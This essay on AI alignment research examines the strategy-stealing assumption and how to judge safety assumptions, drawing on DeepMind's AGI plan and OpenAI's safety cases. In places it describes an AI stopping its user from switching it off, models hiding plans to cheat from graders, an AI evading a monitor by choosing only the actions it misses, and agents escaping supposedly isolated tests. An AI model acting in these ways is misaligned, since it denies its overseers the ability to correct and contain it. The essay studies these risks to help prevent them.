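Christiano calls value drift between generations the most obvious and important way that strategy-stealing has failed in the past. But he is about ten times less worried about it than about other kinds of value drift. His own values exist only because earlier generations gave way to later ones, so he is inclined to do the same for his successors. In 2019 he also saw a good chance that machines would be making most decisions within 60 years, and that handing control to a new generation would then be optional. He worries more about changes that could make people's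 values alien to us, such as genetic engineering.

People also care about things other than the distant future. Suppose that an unaligned AI invests all of its 1% of the world's resources in gaining long-term influence, while people invest only a tenth of their 99%, or 9.9%. The AI's share of the total investment is

1/(1 + 9.9) = 1/10.9 ≈ 9%

Its share of influence could therefore rise from 1% to about 9%. People could have copied its strategy, but they preferred to spend most of their resources on other things.

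Christiano thinks this may give the AI a one-time advantage, and that the majority might be able to recover some of it, for instance by taxing savers. Whether the advantage occurs only once depends on who spends. If a tenth of people save everything and the rest spend everything, the AI's share rises from 1% to about 9% and then stays there, because the savers' 9.9% grows as fast as the AI's 1%.

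But if all people spend nine tenths of what they have in each generation, the AI will control slightly more than half of the total after two generations. Apart from shared growth, it will have 1 unit for every 0.99 that people have.

Dai thought Christiano had dismissed even the one-time loss too easily. If people would wish, after thinking it over, that they had cared more about the long run, they have lost something they really wanted. Dai also pointed out that people's values change over time in inconsistent ways, so someone who always plans to start saving next year may lose ground every year. Christiano replied that he also worried about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future.

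An AI may also be willing to gather resources in ways that people find unacceptable. Dai's example is an AI whose most efficient method involves running large numbers of suffering minds on its computers. The AI might even choose such a method so that people couldn't copy it, although Christiano wasn't sure this was possible. He accepted that strong scruples would probably break the assumption unless the majority could stop anyone who lacked them. He mostly expected people's short-term preferences to be compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but wasn't confident.

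### Dai's doubts about an AI that defers to its user

The 99% argument also requires each group to find a matching strategy and use it. In the comments on Christiano's post, Dai asked what would happen if a user failed to recognize the value of some resource. The resource might be something other than money, such as a strategic location, a good reputation or a technology that takes many years to develop.

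Christiano replied that if the user expects other agents' resources to be more useful, her AI would do better by her own standards to gather the same ones. Dai answered with an example from chess. Someone playing against a superhuman program may know that it is getting better positions but not know how to get equally good ones herself. She can catch up only by letting her own program choose all her moves to win the game, regardless of what she thinks of them.

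In chess this puts her at little disadvantage, because the program has an exact definition of winning. Outside chess, her AI would have only a looser instruction, such as to gain influence and keep her in control, and would have to judge for itself whether it had succeeded.

Dai saw a tension here between competitiveness and corrigibility (accepting correction from people). An AI that goes along with its user's mistakes may fall behind a rival that plans for itself and can exploit those mistakes. If the AI overrules the user, it stays competitive but is harder to correct.

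Christiano answered that the AI should follow the preferences its user would have on reflection. He also imagined that developers would train it to imitate a still smarter AI, which would know as much as any unaligned AI about which resources are useful. Dai replied that such an AI might not be corrigible in the original sense. If its user reached for the off switch, but the AI believed that on reflection they would want it to keep running, it might try to stop them.

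Christiano said that people might want the AI to accept every correction, even those they would not want it to accept on reflection, because that would be more robust. This would make Alice safer, but the AI could no longer protect her from her own mistaken corrections, so the tension Dai described would remain.

Dai also questioned whether people can put off every important decision until they know what they want. In some bargains, the side that commits first has an advantage. In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. A driver who spends too long working out what the other will do may be too late to commit. Dai suggested that in such cases the deadline for deciding might depend on how much computation a civilization has used rather than how much time has passed. People might then reach that deadline just by keeping pace with an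 unaligned AI.

Finnveden thought most computation would be harmless. Designing a better cooling system for computers, for instance, teaches people very little about bargaining. He thought the danger would come mainly from working out how to bargain with civilizations in other worlds. People could forbid their AI to work this out during the competition and later replace it with one that had learned nothing from the competition. He conceded that bargaining with AIs on Earth might also teach people something relevant.

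The chess problem is more urgent than this objection because it could arise as soon as an AI plans better than its user, whereas the objection depends on an unusual theory of bargaining.

### Stopping an AI instead of matching it

Christiano notes at the end of his post that people don't need to match a strategy they can prevent. For example, the X agents could keep the Y agents from building a weapon that would make their threat believable. A majority could ban reckless technologies and outlaw computers that run suffering minds. Christiano thinks that either technical solutions or coordination of this kind could deal with the failures on his list.

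To respond to the danger, the majority has to notice it and agree on what to do. It cannot respond if the AI has already persuaded most of its members, or if the AI it relies on for enforcement is unaligned.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was pessimistic about this kind of defense in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). He argued that causing a catastrophe can be easier than preventing one, and that people with aligned AI may hesitate to take drastic action or break the law, while an out-of-control AI would not. His argument weakens the premise that people always have a strategy as good as the AI's, since people could not protect themselves from a plague released by an AI by releasing another. It also means that a majority could fail to stop the AI despite having far more resources.

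Christiano's point is therefore strongest before the AI has a plague or a weapon to threaten people with. At that stage, even a majority that isn't willing to do everything the AI would do can use its much greater resources to find the AI and shut it down.

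## When an assumption helps and when it hides the problem

People who rely on the strategy-stealing assumption risk an AI doing something they can neither match nor prevent. Every assumption carries the risk of being false, so before relying on one, we need to estimate how likely that is and what would happen if it were.

### How much risk an assumption leaves

Let A stand for the assumption and F for failure. Failure can happen whether A is true or false, so

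P(F) = P(A is false) × P(F if A is false) + P(A is true) × P(F if A is true)

No probability is greater than 1, so P(F) is at most P(A is false) + P(F if A is true), the same limit that applied to Holtman's AI.

Suppose an oversight body has a 5% chance of being too slow to stop an AI, and there is a 2% chance of disaster even if the body is fast enough. The total chance of disaster is then at most 7%. If the developers also know that a slow response would lead to disaster 40% of the time, the first formula gives an exact figure of 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 3.9%.

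Even with a proof that the AI is safe when A is true, the total would still be 2%. To reduce it further, the developers have to make the oversight body faster or make a slow response less dangerous.

The risks add up when an argument needs several assumptions, as with the five premises about an oversight body. If each is independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. With ten assumptions, it is about 60%. To get that chance up to 95% with ten assumptions, each would have to be about 99.5% likely. Researchers rarely have enough evidence about future AI to tell 99.5% from 95%.

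If the assumptions have a 60% chance of holding, there is a 40% chance that the developers can't use the argument to judge how safe they are, which is not the same as a 40% chance of disaster.

### When assumptions fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the assumptions are independent. A developer racing to release a model before its rivals might give inspectors less time, keep fewer records and hesitate to shut the model down. Three assumptions about oversight would then be false for the same reason.

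This makes the product too low if the argument needs every assumption. In the extreme case where five assumptions are always true or false together, all five hold 95% of the time instead of 77%.

The error is much more dangerous when safeguards back each other up, as Holtman's interlocks are meant to. Three safeguards that each fail in 5% of cases would all fail in one case out of 8,000 if they were independent, but in one out of 20 if every failure had the same cause.

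An AI can also make an assumption false. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the bad actions in a test. An AI that took five bad actions at random would have about a 1 in 3 million chance of avoiding detection every time. But an AI that knew which actions the monitor misses could choose only those, and the monitor would never catch it. The developers would have measured the 95% correctly, but they couldn't use it to predict how often the monitor would catch this AI.

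### Five tests for an assumption

Researchers often can't measure the chance that an assumption is false, but they can look for signs that it hides the problem.

A good assumption makes sense to someone who doesn't know the algorithm it is used to defend. For example, people don't need to know how an AI was trained to argue about whether its developers will always have time to retrain it before it does serious damage. But "our training method will not produce a model that fakes its camera images" is a claim about the algorithm, and it is what the researcher was trying to show.

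A helpful assumption should also exclude a class of failure stories that share a cause. In one version of Christiano's camera story, an outside attacker helps the AI. Assuming there are no outside attackers rules out that version, but the AI could still exploit the security hole itself or persuade an employee to help. A researcher who rules out each version separately will soon have many assumptions. The strategy-stealing assumption does better because it excludes every story in which people fall behind only because they don't yet know what they want.

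A researcher can test whether an assumption merely restates the conclusion by replacing the algorithm with the worst one available. If the overseers always understand what an AI is doing and always stop it in time, even the worst algorithm causes no disaster, so the researcher has no reason to prefer a better one. The low-stakes assumption passes this test because a company whose AI learns to write reassuring explanations for bad payments could still slowly go bankrupt. The developers therefore still need a good training signal.

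Someone should be able to check the assumption or make it true. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations to assess its models and safeguards. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will send a team of six for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards.
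- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not lead models to do so.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, people could detect this.

Apollo can investigate these claims with training data, test results and records of suspicious behavior. It will publish its conclusions, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. thezvi welcomes the program but points out that the outside assessors will have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Nobody could run a comparable check on the strategy-stealing assumption, because it concerns every strategy that an AI might use over the long run.

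Finally, people should be able to notice that an assumption is false before it is too late. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that in 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the systems of real organizations during tests that their developers believed were isolated. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published by OpenAI, the company found that its agents were probably responsible for one of these attacks only after the victim had announced it.

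The developers could correct their assumption about isolation because these incidents were not catastrophic. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 major OpenAI releases before he resigned, argues that companies can't count on failures being this mild. He says OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*. If one of those failures is irreversible, the company will learn too late that its assumption was false.

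### The case against adding assumptions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long criticized plans for dealing with AI that rest on questionable assumptions. He objects in particular to people who reason that if an assumption is false, everyone is doomed anyway, so they may as well plan as if it were true.

If a researcher's work could help only in worlds where an assumption is true, it may make sense for her to plan for those worlds, even if the assumption has only a 10% chance of being true. But she should still believe that the chance is 10%. If she plans around three independent assumptions that each have a 10% chance, the chance that all three are true is one in a thousand.

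Raymond Arnold, who designs planning exercises, watched three fairly young alignment researchers lose track of this difference. He gave them a level of the puzzle game Baba Is You. Players normally learn how a level works by moving around in it, but Arnold asked for a complete plan in advance. They wrote down each step with the probability that it would work and had to guess how any unfamiliar part of the level behaved.

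Arnold ran the sessions separately, and they went much the same way. The researcher studied the level and concluded that it looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. He gave that assumption about a 70% chance, tried the plan and failed. He then found another doubtful assumption, again gave it about 70%, and failed again. One participant lowered his estimate to 60%. The three participants made three attempts each, and all nine predictions were wrong.

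If the assumptions had been independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance of nine failures would have been about one in 50,000. The participants seem to have raised their estimates because they needed the assumptions to be true. Researchers who get stuck in Christiano's loop are tempted to do the same.

The exercise is weak evidence about how often this happens in research. It had only three participants, and Arnold notes that puzzle designers deliberately make their levels counterintuitive. A later group, which included more experienced people, did better. One solved the level on the first try, and another failed but had given himself a suitably low chance of success. A third gave himself about a 50% chance on each of three attempts. He had expected surprises, but the mistakes in his plans were still not the kind he expected.

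The first three participants had stated their assumptions and put a number on each, which is more than most researchers do. Arnold advises going further, and he is more hopeful about researchers who list their basic assumptions and work out what they would do if each one were false.

### The case for adding them

An explicit assumption lets researchers divide the work. In the safety case based on debate, for example, one group can try to stop models from avoiding arguments that would win during training, while another studies the biases of human judges. Each group can assume that the other will succeed. But this helps only if every part has someone working on it, including the catastrophes that an assumption of low stakes sets aside, and researchers may prefer the parts where progress is easiest.

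Writing an assumption down also lets other people challenge it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi questions whether AI systems can remain "mere tools" under human supervision. He expects companies to face strong competitive pressure to give AI more autonomy, even if they know how to avoid doing so. A plan that relies on AI remaining a tool could look complete until someone states that premise and readers ask who will resist the pressure.

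A researcher who refuses to add assumptions may still make them without noticing. The cryptographers who analyzed SSH left the length field out of their model, which amounted to assuming that attackers could not exploit it. Yudkowsky's criticism applies to both stated and hidden assumptions, but a stated one is easier to correct, as long as the person who states it does not then treat it as more likely to be true.

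### Why the reason for studying the worst case matters

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that people have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them. The reason affects which assumptions a researcher can add. Here are four possible reasons:

| Reason for assuming the worst | An acceptable assumption | An unacceptable assumption |
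|---|---|---|
| An intelligent attacker will look for the weakest point | The attacker cannot reach a certain computer | The attacker will probably overlook a known flaw |
| Even a small chance of disaster is too high | A claim with very strong evidence behind it | A claim that is merely likely |
| Extreme cases are simpler to study | A claim that leaves the hard part of the problem in place, even if it isn't true today | A claim that removes the hard part |
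| People tend to be too optimistic about their plans | A claim the researcher would have accepted before getting stuck | A claim the researcher accepts because nothing else has worked |

Christiano studies the worst case partly because it makes research easier, so he can assume low stakes for now. A company deciding whether to let an AI control a power grid considers the worst case because one mistake could be disastrous, so it can't assume low stakes.

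Similarly, Holtman's assumption about mispredictions could be good enough if the errors are rare accidents, but not if the AI's search for plans finds them the way an attacker would.

### Google DeepMind's background assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). It considers AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and states five assumptions about how that AI will develop. The last column of this table gives the paper's own comments on the first and last assumptions and, for the other three, what follows from how the paper uses them.

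| Assumption | Effect on the plan | What changes if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep using today's general approach, which relies on learning, search and more computing power | Study safeguards that suit this approach | If progress stalls, there is less danger to prevent. If a new approach takes over, the team must fundamentally reconsider the plan |
| AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level | Use AI to help people oversee AI | Human overseers might be enough |
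| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030 | Favor safeguards that developers can add quickly | If it is clearly far off, there is time for slower methods with stronger guarantees |
| AI that does research could greatly speed up progress | Prepare to use AI for safety research too | People have more time to notice and fix problems |
| Capabilities will not jump suddenly unless computing power or research effort does | Test safeguards as AI improves, and plan only for the next few increases in scale | Developers could face a major problem that they failed to foresee |

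The three assumptions in the middle make the plan more cautious. If they are false, Google DeepMind will have prepared for dangers that are smaller or further away than it assumed. The first and last assumptions rule out failure stories, so it matters much more whether they are true.

Shah and colleagues argue for the first assumption in detail. They cite estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and that a run using 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's could be feasible by 2030. They also argue that rival approaches lack comparable investment and expertise. They admit this isn't decisive, since science has often abandoned one approach for another.

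The last assumption limits how much AI can improve for a given increase in computing power and research effort, but not how much it can improve in a month. Suppose safety researchers need to test a model each time its developers double these inputs. They have a year for each test if doubling takes a year, but only a week if AI does the research and the inputs double every week. The assumption could be true in both cases, so the plan also requires safety research to speed up along with everything else.

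These assumptions do well on most of the five tests. None refers to a particular safeguard, and each covers a large class of stories. People can partly check the first and last by watching how AI develops. But they may not notice a sudden jump soon enough, because the jump itself would be the first clear evidence that the assumption was false.

The plan also leaves some dangers for later or for other people, and anyone who relies on it has to add these to the list. One is gradual disempowerment, which Shah and colleagues put outside the paper's scope because it needs its own approach. Another is goal drift, in which an AI changes its concepts, and with them its goals, while thinking about a task. They set this aside partly because they expected AI to remain much worse than people at learning from new situations. They described ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to test this ability, as easy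 for people and hard for AI.

They recommended watching this ability so that people would notice if goal drift became more plausible. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original version of ARC-AGI, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. A high score on these puzzles removes one reason to put off the problem, though it doesn't show that a model's goals will drift.

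### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). If the context changes, the safety case may no longer apply.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which an advanced model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

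The guidelines deal with alignment training, containment and monitoring. A safety case built on them would have to assume, among other things, that training does not reward cheating, that the AI cannot leave its test environment, and that monitors will detect it if it misbehaves. The most detailed account of how OpenAI would question such assumptions comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site:

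- **Written dissent.** Another team member looks for weaknesses in the safety case and makes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- **Individual vetoes.** Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can stop the run.
- **Automatic pauses.** If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run pauses.
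- **A plan for new evidence.** If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The written dissent could help with the problem in Arnold's exercise, because the person who estimates the risk isn't the one who needs the plan to work. But the dissenters and the leaders with vetoes all work for OpenAI, and pressure to release a model could influence them all at once. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would ideally give the board and technical staff vetoes as well.

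OpenAI also wants to avoid making one of its own assumptions false. Its monitors read a model's written step-by-step reasoning, which is useful only if the reasoning shows what the model is planning. If the automated graders could see this reasoning, they might punish a model for writing down a plan to cheat, and the model could learn to cheat without writing it down. The guidelines therefore keep the reasoning hidden from the graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

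The Indian Express also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a combination of alignment, isolation, blocking safeguards and monitoring that extends from training to public release. These layers reduce the company's dependence on any one assumption, but only if no single cause can defeat several of them.

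thezvi calls the guidelines a good list of aspirations, and thinks that fully implementing them would be a great improvement. He worries about relying on a list of risks, though, and doubts that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. A safety case can include a section on residual risk and still leave out a danger that nobody has thought of.

In December 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should have to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever their models are about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the focus at the first level would be on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Developers would then have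 to recheck the assumption that people can monitor their models just when it was most likely to stop being true.

This depends on setting the levels with a measure that rises when the danger does. OpenAI favors combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If the other evaluations also missed those improvements, a model could become much harder to monitor without reaching the level at which its developers have to check.
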